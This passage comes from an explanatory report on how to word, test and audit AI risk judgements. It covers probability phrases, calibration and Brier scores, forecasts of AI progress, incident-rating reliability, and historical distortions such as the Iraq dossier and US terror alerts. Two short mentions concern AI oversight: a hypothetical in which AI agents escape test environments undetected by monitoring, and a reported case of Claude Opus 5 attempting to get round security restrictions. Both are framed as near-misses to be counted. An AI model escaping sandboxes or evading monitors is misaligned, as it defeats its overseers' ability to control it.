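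If readers still take "unlikely" as a comment on the quality of the research, putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences will not have kept the two ideas apart. Readers might ignore a 15 per cent chance of disaster because they think nobody really knows anything about it.

People also agree less about what negative words mean. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) also found that negative wording harmed people's judgements, but it used data from the 2009 experiment with the double negatives, so it is weaker evidence than the intelligence statements.

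Positive phrases such as "there is a small chance" aren't neutral either, because they draw attention to the reasons why something might happen. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was said to have "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was called "quite uncertain", even though other people had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. A government that replaced "a catastrophe is unlikely" with "there is a small chance of a catastrophe" might therefore make people more willing to act without changing how likely they think one is. Whether that corrects a bias or creates one depends on how worried they should have been before the change.

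The order of words and numbers may matter too. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research by Jenkins and colleagues, who compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". When "unlikely" came first, people tended to choose outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, as if the word meant "never". When the number came first, their answers fell about equally above and below the correct one. If this also holds for AI reports, which would be inexpensive to test, "15% chance (unlikely)" would be safer than the usual order.

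### When the event would be terrible

The same word can also mean different things for mild and severe events. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments on this. In one, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that doctors soften bad news out of politeness, and patients know this and adjust for it.

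Officials could treat AI reports in the same way. If a panel of scientists writes that mass deaths are "very unlikely", a minister may suspect that the scientists are being diplomatic and assume a higher probability. But the review also found that people give a word a lower probability when the event it describes is rare. An AI catastrophe would be unprecedented as well as severe, so the two effects could push the minister's estimate in opposite directions.

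In their 2009 article, Budescu and colleagues cite climate research by Patt and Schrag, who found that writers and readers interpret probability words differently and that the severity of the event affects the interpretation. Patt and Schrag suspected that the public might therefore underestimate the IPCC's probabilities. So nobody can safely predict whether readers will take "very unlikely" too seriously or not seriously enough when it describes an AI disaster, and a writer who chooses a stronger or weaker word to compensate is guessing.

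### Experts and other languages

Experts have these problems too. In the survey by Kause and colleagues, IPCC authors often missed the official bands, and they gave wider ranges when a term appeared in a sentence from a report than when they saw it alone. An organisation that tests its vocabulary as a bare list of words will therefore overestimate how well readers understand it.

Translation adds another source of error. Rakotondravony and colleagues told people they would win a prize if they drew an orange tile from a set of orange and grey ones. In one task, people coloured a grid of 100 tiles to match a phrase, and in the other they chose a phrase to match a grid. When 40 of the 100 tiles were orange, Arabic speakers used 15 of the 18 phrases between them, while Mandarin speakers used only 7. People agreed more when the chance was above 80 per cent.

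Some of the differences between languages came from the translations. The native speakers who prepared the study translated "likely" as "possible" in French and "möglich" in German, which usually mean only "possible". A professional translator of a United Nations report might do better. But these translators were fluent in English and worked in groups of three with a procedure for reaching agreement, which is more care than a newspaper would take over one word. Numbers need no translation, which is a strong reason to include them in international reports.

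The two tasks also gave different results. When people coloured a grid to represent a phrase, they made it more extreme than the grids they would use that phrase to describe. A writer might therefore choose "highly likely" for an 80 per cent chance, and a reader with the same language and habits might still take it to mean 90 per cent (the figures are invented). Asking writers what they mean by a phrase isn't enough to show how readers will understand it.

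### Language models as readers and drafters

Many officials now use language models to summarise long reports, and some writers use them for first drafts. A model may have to interpret "unlikely" in one document and express the same judgement in another, so how it interprets the word matters as well as how officials do.

Early language models did not reliably interpret probability phrases as people do. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 123 people on 17 phrases. GPT-4's answers differed significantly from the people's on 12 of them, and its median for "likely" was 15 points from theirs. Switching from English to Chinese shifted its estimate for "we doubt" by 40 points. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

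In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 more recent models on 11 words. Even the newest of these models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, are behind today's best. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did and gave them broadly similar probabilities, but they tended to give both positive and negative words higher probabilities than people did. The gap was largest for "possible", which the models put at about 51 per cent on average and people at 37.

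The study's abstract describes a "systematic upward bias" for negative words, but the results section puts the additional bias for these words at about 2 percentage points and calls it "suggestive rather than established". The general upward shift is better supported. If a model writes "unlikely" to mean a 25 per cent chance and the reader takes it to mean 18 per cent (again, invented figures), the summary will understate the model's estimate of the risk.

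The comparison used words without surrounding text. The volunteers who read whole sentences about climate in 2009 gave "unlikely" a fairly high median of 33 per cent. If a model assigns "unlikely" a higher probability than people do when they see it in a word list, its estimate may still be at least as close as theirs to what readers of a real report understand.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number and asked for a word that expressed it, then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. This test reasonably approximates one model drafting a report and another summarising it.

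| Model | Average error after the round trip |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |

A model that always answered "50" would have an average error of 25 points. The smallest models did about as badly or slightly worse, so a ministry that uses a small, cheap model to summarise hundreds of reports could lose most of the information in the reports' likelihood words. Asking models to explain their answers made the answers more consistent but didn't remove the upward shift. One model misinterpreted the researchers' question and estimated how likely somebody was to type it.

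Another problem could matter more for AI risk. Petridis and colleagues report Belem and colleagues' finding that models give the same phrase a higher probability when it comes with a statement the model treats as true. People do this too, but much less. A model trained on a lot of writing about dangerous AI, or a lot of reassurance, might shift a panel's "unlikely" toward that view when it paraphrases the report.

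Neither study gave the models an official key. A government office can put the key in its instructions and tell the model to copy every likelihood phrase exactly, with its numbers. A simple program could then check that each percentage in the original judgements also appears in the summary. That would be more dependable than trusting the model to paraphrase well, but it works only if the original report has numbers to copy.

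### A test for AI reports

An AI company or scientific panel can base its own test largely on the experiments on climate and intelligence reports. It should test whole sentences from a draft, including at least one about a severe but improbable event, one that uses a capability tier and one that describes a precautionary designation. "High" and "Critical", unlike "likely", don't correspond to a percentage, so questions about them should check whether readers know what kind of thing they grade.

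The test needs officials, journalists and members of the public like those who will use the report, in every language in which the organisation publishes. About 200 members of the public per format is a sensible number, and Wintle and colleagues had slightly more. Officials are harder to recruit, and an organisation may get no more than 40.

Testers should randomly assign the version each person sees. For likelihood, the versions could be the word alone, the word with a key at the front, "very unlikely (5%)", "5% chance (very unlikely)" and "a small chance (5%)". For tiers, they could be "High", "High capability" and "High capability, before safeguards". The sentences should otherwise be identical and contain no double negatives. To measure the effect of severity, testers should show some people the same phrase attached to a milder event.

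*Tasks and measures.* The pass marks below are suggestions, and an organisation could defend others.

| Task | What to measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Give the probability that the authors meant | Answers inside the published band | 70% |
| Say which of two events is more probable | Correct answers | 90% |
| Say whether "High" describes what the model can do or the risk left after safeguards | Correct answers | 80% |
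| Say whether tests have shown that the model reached the tier, or only failed to rule it out | Correct answers | 80% |
| Rate the strength of the evidence from 1 to 5 | Difference between "very unlikely (5%)" and "a small chance (5%)" | Under half a point |
| Choose one of four responses, from "do nothing" to "stop the release" | Choices that the authors consider reasonable | 70% |
| Recall the probability a day later, without the text | Answers inside the published band | 50% |

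The last two tasks address the open-book problem. If brackets improve people's answers during the test but not their choices or their memory, they are less useful than the existing experiments suggest. The organisation should also give the same sentences to the language models its readers use, and test the resulting summaries in the same way.

The organisation has to publish the pass marks before it collects any answers, or it will be tempted to lower them to fit the results. If the true share of readers who understand a term is slightly below 70 per cent, a small sample could easily score above 70 per cent by chance. One solution is to require that the whole 95 per cent margin of error lies above the mark. For a mark of 70 per cent, this means about 153 correct answers out of 200, or 34 out of 40. Each group of readers and each language has to pass separately, since the overall average could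 be good even if most officials misunderstood.

A wide band is easier to hit than a narrow one. Somebody who answers at random has a one in three chance of landing in "unlikely (0–33%)" and a one in a hundred chance of landing in "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)". An organisation could therefore pass the test by making its bands so wide that officials learn almost nothing from them. To prevent this, it should fix the bands before the test and use the scores to compare formats, not to favour the key with the widest ranges. If a term fails, the organisation should rewrite the sentence and test it on new readers with the same pass mark.

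## Checking whether the ratings prove accurate

Even if every reader understands that "very unlikely (5%)" means one chance in 20, the 5 per cent may still be wrong. Checking it requires recording many forecasts and later comparing them with what happened. Most experience with this comes from forecasting world politics, though researchers have now scored some forecasts about AI too.

### Calibration and the Brier score

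A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. Suppose analysts consider ten possible cyberattacks and three of them happen. Ana gave every attack a 30 per cent chance. She was perfectly calibrated, but nobody could have used her forecasts to decide which attacks to prepare for. Ben gave 90 per cent to the three that happened and 10 per cent to the other seven. His forecasts were far more useful, though slightly too cautious, since all the attacks he rated at 90 per cent happened.

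The Brier score measures this difference. It squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Ana scores 0.49 (0.7²) on each of the three attacks that happened and 0.09 (0.3²) on each of the others, for an average of 0.21. Ben's gap is always 0.1, so his average is 0.01. Someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

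An average Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error

Variance depends only on how often the events happen, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both analysts. Discrimination measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, and calibration error measures how far the percentages are from the actual frequencies. Ana's score is 0.21 − 0 + 0, and Ben's is 0.21 − 0.21 + 0.01.

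The score for a single forecast reveals very little. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a 60 per cent chance that Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria by the end of 2018. He stayed in power, so the forecast scores 0.36. But 60 per cent might have been a sensible estimate, and only a long series of forecasts could show whether the forecaster was usually right.

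### Six years of Canadian forecasts

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put a number on each forecast in the internal versions of their reports but left the numbers out of the finished ones.

In 94 per cent of cases, the forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent. Their average Brier score was 0.074, and they explained 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock explained about 20 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups answered different questions, and some of the Canadian questions were fairly easy, such as whether certain countries would start a war within six months.

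The Canadian analysts were underconfident, unlike the national security officials in Friedman's later survey. Mandel and Barnes think this may be because analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. The analysts were more cautious on the questions that mattered most to policy. An AI panel's writers also answer to critical readers, so they might be underconfident too, but only scoring their forecasts would show whether they are.

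Organisations can correct a consistent bias once they have measured it. Mandel and Barnes changed every 75 per cent forecast to 90, every 25 to 10, and so on, which cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to design it, so it would probably work less well on new ones, and they advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before copying it. The correction carries a further risk for an AI panel because it also changes 10 per cent to zero. This improves the average score but would report a one in ten chance of catastrophe as no chance.

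Some forecasts couldn't be scored. About a fifth of those with numbers had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event precisely enough. Another 16 per cent of the original forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" and "might". When Mandel and Barnes treated these as forecasts of 50 per cent, the Brier score rose to 0.097, which is still good. Even with clear forecasts, deciding what happened takes judgement. Two outside experts coded the same 50 outcomes and agreed on 90 per cent of them.

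Researchers can also score forecasts expressed in words if they know which numbers the words stand for. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. If researchers don't know the numbers, they have to guess what the writers meant. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* discusses a study in which people read American intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities the reports implied. These estimates correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts, so the study may have partly measured the readers' accuracy instead of the reports'.

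### How much accuracy words lose

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace numbers. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a band, as if the forecaster had used the word for that band and the reader had assumed the midpoint, and then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

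| Forecasters | Original score | US key | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% worse | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% worse | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% worse | 40.4% worse | 236.1% worse | 562.0% worse |

Friedman and colleagues correctly conclude that putting forecasts into words consistently reduces their accuracy, but an agency with ordinary forecasters could reasonably accept a loss as small as 0.7 per cent in return for readable prose. The superforecasters, who were the best 2 per cent of participants each year, lose much more. Their average losses look so dramatic partly because their original scores were often close to zero, where a tiny change is a large percentage. But their median loss was still large, at 55 per cent, with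 three bands, which is all an organisation has if it grades a risk only as low, medium or high.

The American key does better than seven equal bands because its end bands are narrow. If a superforecaster says 1 per cent and the event doesn't happen, the score is 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to the middle of the American 1–5 per cent band raises the score to 0.0009, while rounding it to the middle of a 0–14 per cent band raises the score to 0.0049.

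Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which tries to forecast mass killings, that precise numbers helped most with very rare events. In the published results, the benefit depends on who is forecasting. Rounding to seven equal bands made superforecasters' most extreme estimates 86 per cent worse on average, but it slightly improved the median score for the whole group. Evidently, many people who say 1 per cent are not accurate enough to justify that figure. A panel therefore has a better case for printing "0.5%" if its members have shown that they can tell it from 5 per cent. Education and mathematical ability did not predict who benefited from precision, but an hour of training and working in a team did. The forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average, so we can't tell from them how much precision would help in a forecast for 2035.

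### Rare disasters barely change the score

Suppose the true chance of a disaster this year is 0.1 per cent. An analyst writes "almost no chance (1–5%)", and a minister takes the midpoint, 3 per cent. The expected Brier penalty for this error is the square of the difference, (0.03 − 0.001)², or about 0.0008. The table compares this with an equally large error in the middle of the scale.

| True chance | Chance the reader assumes | Expected Brier penalty | Expected harm, compared with the truth |
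|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.9% | 0.0008 | 1.06 times |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.0008 | 30 times |

The first error hardly matters, but the second would lead a government to expect an average loss of $3 billion instead of $100 million from a $100 billion disaster. It could waste a great deal of money or ban something useful because of a mistake that barely changes the Brier score. The opposite mistake, reading a 3 per cent chance as 0.1 per cent, also barely changes the score, but it leads the government to prepare far too little.

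A logarithmic score, which Friedman and colleagues also used, penalises errors near zero more heavily, but it still needs events to score. If the chance of a disaster is 0.1 per cent a year, 20 years without one are about 98 per cent likely. If the chance is 3 per cent a year, they are about 54 per cent likely. Those 20 years would therefore favour the lower estimate by less than two to one. It would take a century without a disaster to favour it by 19 to one, and AI systems will not stay the same for nearly that long.

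An organisation can check its small probabilities by pooling many forecasts. If it gives 500 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance each, about five should happen, and 20 would show that something is wrong with its estimates. But this tests how well it forecasts ordinary rare events, such as a cyberattack that closes a particular port, and it might do that well while being very poor at forecasting the loss of control over AI.

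### Indicators that can stand in for a catastrophe

A forecast of a catastrophe that can happen only once can be scored at most once, and after human extinction nobody would be left to score it. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, a research proposal, suggests holding forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy while looking for better ways to settle long-term debates.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, had 22 people who disagreed about AI work together to find questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds the most. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12 per cent. This is a good way to choose indicators because both sides say beforehand what an answer would mean. If nothing that could happen by 2030 would change either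 side's estimate, officials learn that near-term evidence won't resolve the disagreement.

Forecasts of capability are easier to score because new models arrive every few months. In June 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* included near-term forecasts of METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. These forecasts test whether people understand how fast AI is improving, but not whether they know how likely somebody is to misuse it.

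Near-misses are closer to the harm. Suppose a company's AI agents escape their test environments 100 times a year and its monitoring misses one escape in 1,000 (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one unnoticed escape is then about 10 per cent a year. The company can count the escapes and estimate how many its monitoring misses by staging some of its own. It could forecast both numbers for the following year and score the forecasts. The weak point is the assumption that next year's agents will be no better at avoiding the monitoring than this year's.

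### What scored forecasts show about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to AI achievements that later happened.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
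|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. Faster progress in language models would raise all four results at once, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. The same people expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured, so they evidently didn't underestimate technology in general.

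Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did not beat simple rules such as predicting no change or a continuing trend. The median forecast of the whole group was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason for a panel to collect separate estimates.

Accuracy on these near-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Forecasters who were right about 2025 were about as worried about extinction as those who were wrong, so a panel can't yet use track records to settle the disagreement between 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. Near-term scores are still useful for exposing errors in forecasts of capability.

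Experts were too cautious again at the end of 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 14 per cent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, a model had scored 33 per cent. It did so by solving five of 15 problems, so luck may have affected the exact score.

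In another survey, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, forecast what would happen in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts were close on most of the five AI tests. They were too low for a cybersecurity test (62 per cent; the result was 82) and for the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies ($16 billion; the result was $30.4 billion), and too high for the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem.

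Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk levels, a rare test of forecasts about official AI ratings. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that cybersecurity would go from low to medium, 65 per cent that model autonomy would do the same, and 30 per cent that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high. All three increases happened, giving the medians a Brier score of 0.26. That is slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

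Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI had dropped that category by then. The same revision changed the levels, so the next survey could not repeat the other questions in the same form. A forecast about a level is partly a forecast of what the company will decide, since it may raise the level as a precaution or rewrite the definition.

Some forecasters overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its writers, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups over 18 months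 and judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

The results also depend on what people were forecasting. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, someone could forecast every benchmark score correctly and still overestimate what AI can do in practice. A panel that finds its benchmark forecasts too low should correct those forecasts, but it has no grounds to raise its estimates of harm by the same amount.

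### Whether two people would give the same rating

A severity rating describes something that has already happened, so there is no later outcome to compare it with. The usual check is whether two people who rate the same incident separately choose the same level. The percentage of matching ratings can overstate reliability, because most incidents get the lowest level for most kinds of harm. Suppose two people each rate 85 of 100 incidents "negligible" and 15 "minor". If they assigned those ratings at random, they would still agree on about 75. If they actually agree on 90, they have gone about 61 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, a measure called Cohen's kappa. A severity scale needs a version of kappa that counts "minor" against "catastrophic" as a worse disagreement than "minor" against "substantial".

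MIT says the language model behind its *AI Incident Tracker* agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is forthcoming. Until MIT publishes the figures, readers can't tell whether the experts agree closely or often differ.

A language model can rate thousands of incidents, but it may make the same mistake every time, and such mistakes don't average out. If the developers switch to a new model that rates financial losses as more severe, the world will suddenly seem more dangerous. They can guard against this by having each new model re-rate a fixed set of old incidents before anyone compares ratings from different years.

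Even if the severity levels are accurate for each incident, they may be misleading about AI harm as a whole, because people submit reports to the database voluntarily. MIT warns that this biases the sample. Someone will probably report a chatbot that insults a celebrity, but a company that loses money to a faulty AI agent has strong reason to keep the loss private.

### Counting harm without counting use

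Incident databases count harms, but hardly anyone counts the occasions on which harm could have occurred. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If a database records 100 incidents one year and 200 the next while AI use triples, incidents per use have fallen by a third, but people reading a headline would see only that incidents had doubled.

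Self-driving cars are the exception, because companies and regulators know how many miles the cars have travelled and can calculate crashes per million miles. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make or see. About 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, according to a Harvard report that Santoro cites, but employers don't have to disclose how many hiring decisions AI influences.

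In medicine the difficulty is choosing what to count. In a hypothetical hospital, ten patients come to harm after doctors use AI.

| What the hospital counts | Number in a year | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Every output from an AI system | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Decisions in which a doctor responded to AI advice | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Patient visits that involved AI | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

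All three rates are correct, and a company selling the software will prefer the first. Santoro thinks the second could be measured if medical records showed when AI had given advice, but most do not. None of the rates shows that AI caused the harm, which would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors worked without it. The rate for a particular group can also be much higher than the overall rate, so Santoro wants hospitals to break the figures down by race, gender and insurance status.

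Companies that run AI agents already know how many responses they monitor, a number outsiders lack. Anthropic reported attempts by Claude Opus 5 to get round security restrictions as a share of its monitored responses, and other developers could report near-misses the same way. Regulators could ask for the total number of monitored responses whenever a company reports an incident.

### What a yearly audit would record

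An organisation that uses a fixed vocabulary for AI risk should publish an audit every year, preferably conducted by people who did not write the forecasts. The entries below are invented.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Forecasts that fell due | 60, of which 49 had clear outcomes and 11 did not |
| Results for each word | "Likely (55–80%)": 17 of 20 came true |
| Brier score, with simple rules for comparison | Panel 0.15; "no change" 0.17; "trend continues" 0.14 |
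| Small probabilities, taken together | 40 events at an average of 2%; about one expected, two happened |
| Precautionary designations | Three made; one confirmed, one removed, one undecided |
| Repeat ratings of incidents | 100 rated twice; 78 at the same level, 17 one level apart, five further apart |
| Near-misses and use | 14 in 2.1 million agent runs; last year, nine in 600,000 |
| Changes to definitions | Threshold for "severe" raised in May |

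The near-misses rose from nine to 14, but the rate fell from 15 to about seven per million runs. The panel did slightly worse than it would have by simply extending the trend, so officials might ask what its expertise had added. This comparison also discourages a panel from choosing easy questions to improve its score, since simple rules like this one would do well on those too.

One year of forecasts is rarely enough to judge whether a word is being used accurately. If 17 out of 20 forecasts rated "likely" come true, the rate is 85 per cent, which is above the band for that word, but with so few forecasts the true rate could be anywhere from about 64 to 95 per cent. The auditors should add each year's results to the earlier ones before telling anyone to change how they use the word. The Canadian unit produced almost 300 numbered forecasts a year, so a panel that makes only 20 will need much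 longer to get a clear answer.

The auditors should score every forecast under the definitions that applied when the panel made it. If the panel drops a category, it should keep rating that category privately until the outstanding forecasts fall due.

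## Keeping euphemism and pressure out of the wording

A yearly audit can score only what an organisation published, so if someone softened a judgement or cut a warning beforehand, the auditors will grade the edited version. Four kinds of distortion matter most, and each can exaggerate a danger or play it down.

| Distortion | What happens | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Softer noun | A writer names an event after its mildest feature | The phrase would still be true if nobody outside had been affected |
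| Dropped caveat | An editor keeps the judgement and cuts the warning about its evidence | The summary is firmer than the assessment behind it |
| Moved threshold | The label stays the same, but people apply it by a different standard | The same evidence would have earned another label last year, or on a related subject |
| Convenient level | Officials leave a level high or low because changing it is awkward | Nobody can say what would change it |

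### Warnings lost on the way to the Iraq dossier

In September 2002, Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It drew on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the senior officials who weigh intelligence for British ministers. More than a year after the fall of Saddam Hussein, nobody had found such weapons. A committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported on the intelligence in July 2004.

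In its assessment of 9 September 2002, the JIC admitted that it had "little intelligence" on Iraq's doctrine for chemical and biological weapons and knew little about Iraq's work on them since late 1998. Salon (2004) compared this with the dossier's assurance that the intelligence "builds our understanding of Iraq's capabilities". Pullinger (2004), in *What the Butler said*, contrasts the JIC's description of its intelligence as "sporadic and patchy" with Blair's statement to Parliament that it was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

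Some of the damage came from reusing a text written for different readers. The September assessment was meant to help the armed forces plan, and Butler thought its "precautionary judgements" were appropriate for that. A general deciding whether to pack protective suits should allow for nerve gas even if the chance of meeting it is one in five. But the dossier repeated these judgements in shortened form, without the caveats, according to the passages of Butler's report quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, a later official investigation. A voter who reads them without the caveats will think they describe what Iraq has. AI companies run the same risk with precautionary designations, because a summary for a minister can easily shorten "treated as High" to "High".

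Butler noted that experienced readers would have seen the warnings in the original assessments and allowed for them, but the public did not have those assessments. According to the extracts in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, Butler concluded that the dossier's judgements went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence but not beyond them. An editor could therefore have checked every sentence against the evidence and approved them all.

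The dossier's drafters wrote "we judge" before a claim that Iraq could deploy some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Brian Jones's section of the Defence Intelligence Staff didn't object to including the claim, but thought it should say "intelligence suggests" instead. Senior officials considered the objection but didn't act on it. After the war, MI6 withdrew the report the claim was based on.

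Nobody seems to have lied, so a rule against lying would not have caught these problems. Butler found "no evidence of deliberate distortion" (PBS, 2004), but he called the missing warnings a serious failing. The judge Lord Hutton, who ran a separate inquiry, thought the JIC's chairman might have been "subconsciously influenced" when Blair's press staff suggested wording, according to a British Academy article.

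Sir Richard Dearlove, head of MI6 when the dossier was published, told the Iraq Inquiry that he was happy with it as a statement of "what we believed at the time". That is a fair answer to a charge of dishonesty, but a caveat describes the evidence, and the public needed to know how thin it was even if the spies sincerely believed their conclusions.

Butler's report also contains a case of a moved threshold. He found that the JIC had used "a different burden of proof" for Iraq's chemical and biological programmes than for its nuclear one, and tended to infer that a banned programme existed when the evidence could be read either way. This was understandable, since Iraq had used chemical weapons before and had deceived United Nations inspectors, and MI6 had no agents with first-hand knowledge. But nobody announced the lower standard, so a reader who trusted the nuclear judgements had no reason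 to trust the others less. AI companies have moved thresholds too, but when Anthropic redefined automated research, it did so in published revisions that outsiders can compare.

### A terror alert that got stuck

The US government introduced a colour-coded terrorism alert in March 2002, with five levels from green (low) to red (severe). It started at yellow ("elevated"). When an official review began in 2009, the alert had never dropped to blue or green, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

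US officials raised the national terrorism alert from yellow to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, returning it to yellow within 30 days each time. In August 2006 they raised the level for air travel after Britain raised its own alert. The Washington Times (2011) reported that aviation then stayed at orange, and everything else at yellow, for nearly five years. Leaving airports at orange was safer for officials' careers, because they would be blamed for lowering the alert if an attack soon followed.

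Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, described pressure in the other direction in a 2009 book. Shortly before the 2004 presidential election, Osama bin Laden released a videotape criticising President Bush. Ridge wrote that the attorney general, John Ashcroft, "strongly urged" raising the alert level and that the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, supported him. Nobody in Ridge's department agreed. According to ABC News' *Ridge backpedals on pressure to raise terror alert level*, bin Laden had released nearly 20 such tapes since 2001, and this one contained no sign of an imminent attack. Ridge wondered, "Is this about security or politics?" He knew that Bush's approval ratings tended to rise with the alert level.

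The alert level stayed the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush's homeland security secretary speaks out on terror alerts* reported that Rumsfeld's spokesman called the accusation "nonsense" and that Frances Townsend, Bush's homeland security adviser, said politics had never played a role. Ridge himself retreated once the story became news, saying that he wasn't second-guessing his colleagues and that "the process worked", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Ridge* (2009). His account is therefore good evidence that officials argued over the level, but weaker evidence that anyone had a political motive. It does suggest that requiring several departments to agree can stop a politically convenient change.

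The wording was easier to influence than the level. The Los Angeles Times' *Did the Bush White House slant terror alerts to defeat John Kerry?* (2009) reports that Ridge also regretted language inserted in the alert of 1 August 2004, which he had come to think might have been politically motivated. That alert put financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington at orange. Officials lowered the level on 10 November, eight days after the election, and explained that the firms now had permanent protection. That may well be the whole explanation, but the government had no set procedure for lowering a level, so anyone who doubted it had nothing to check the decision against.

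The 2009 review found "at best" indifference to the system and "at worst" a disturbing lack of public confidence, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). Townsend was one of the review's two chairs, so the criticism did not come from Bush's opponents. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records her saying that the alert had worked reasonably well for police and emergency services, who had agreed with the department what each level required of them, but had served the public poorly. During the call, as the council prepared to vote on the system's future, one member assumed that most big cities had been at orange since 2001, and the chairman replied that he thought most of the country was still at yellow.

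The reviewers split evenly on whether to keep colours or any other graded scale. They agreed that if the government kept one, it would need to set criteria for changing the level, lower the baseline and explain afterwards what had happened. Anyone who wanted to keep a level high would have to justify it.

In April 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts about specific threats, each marked "elevated" or "imminent". According to the White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), each alert would summarise the threat, recommend steps people could take and carry an end date. The Christian Science Monitor's *Coming soon on Facebook and Twitter* reported that an alert would lapse after two weeks unless officials renewed it. Under the colour system, airports had stayed at orange for years because officials did nothing to change the level.

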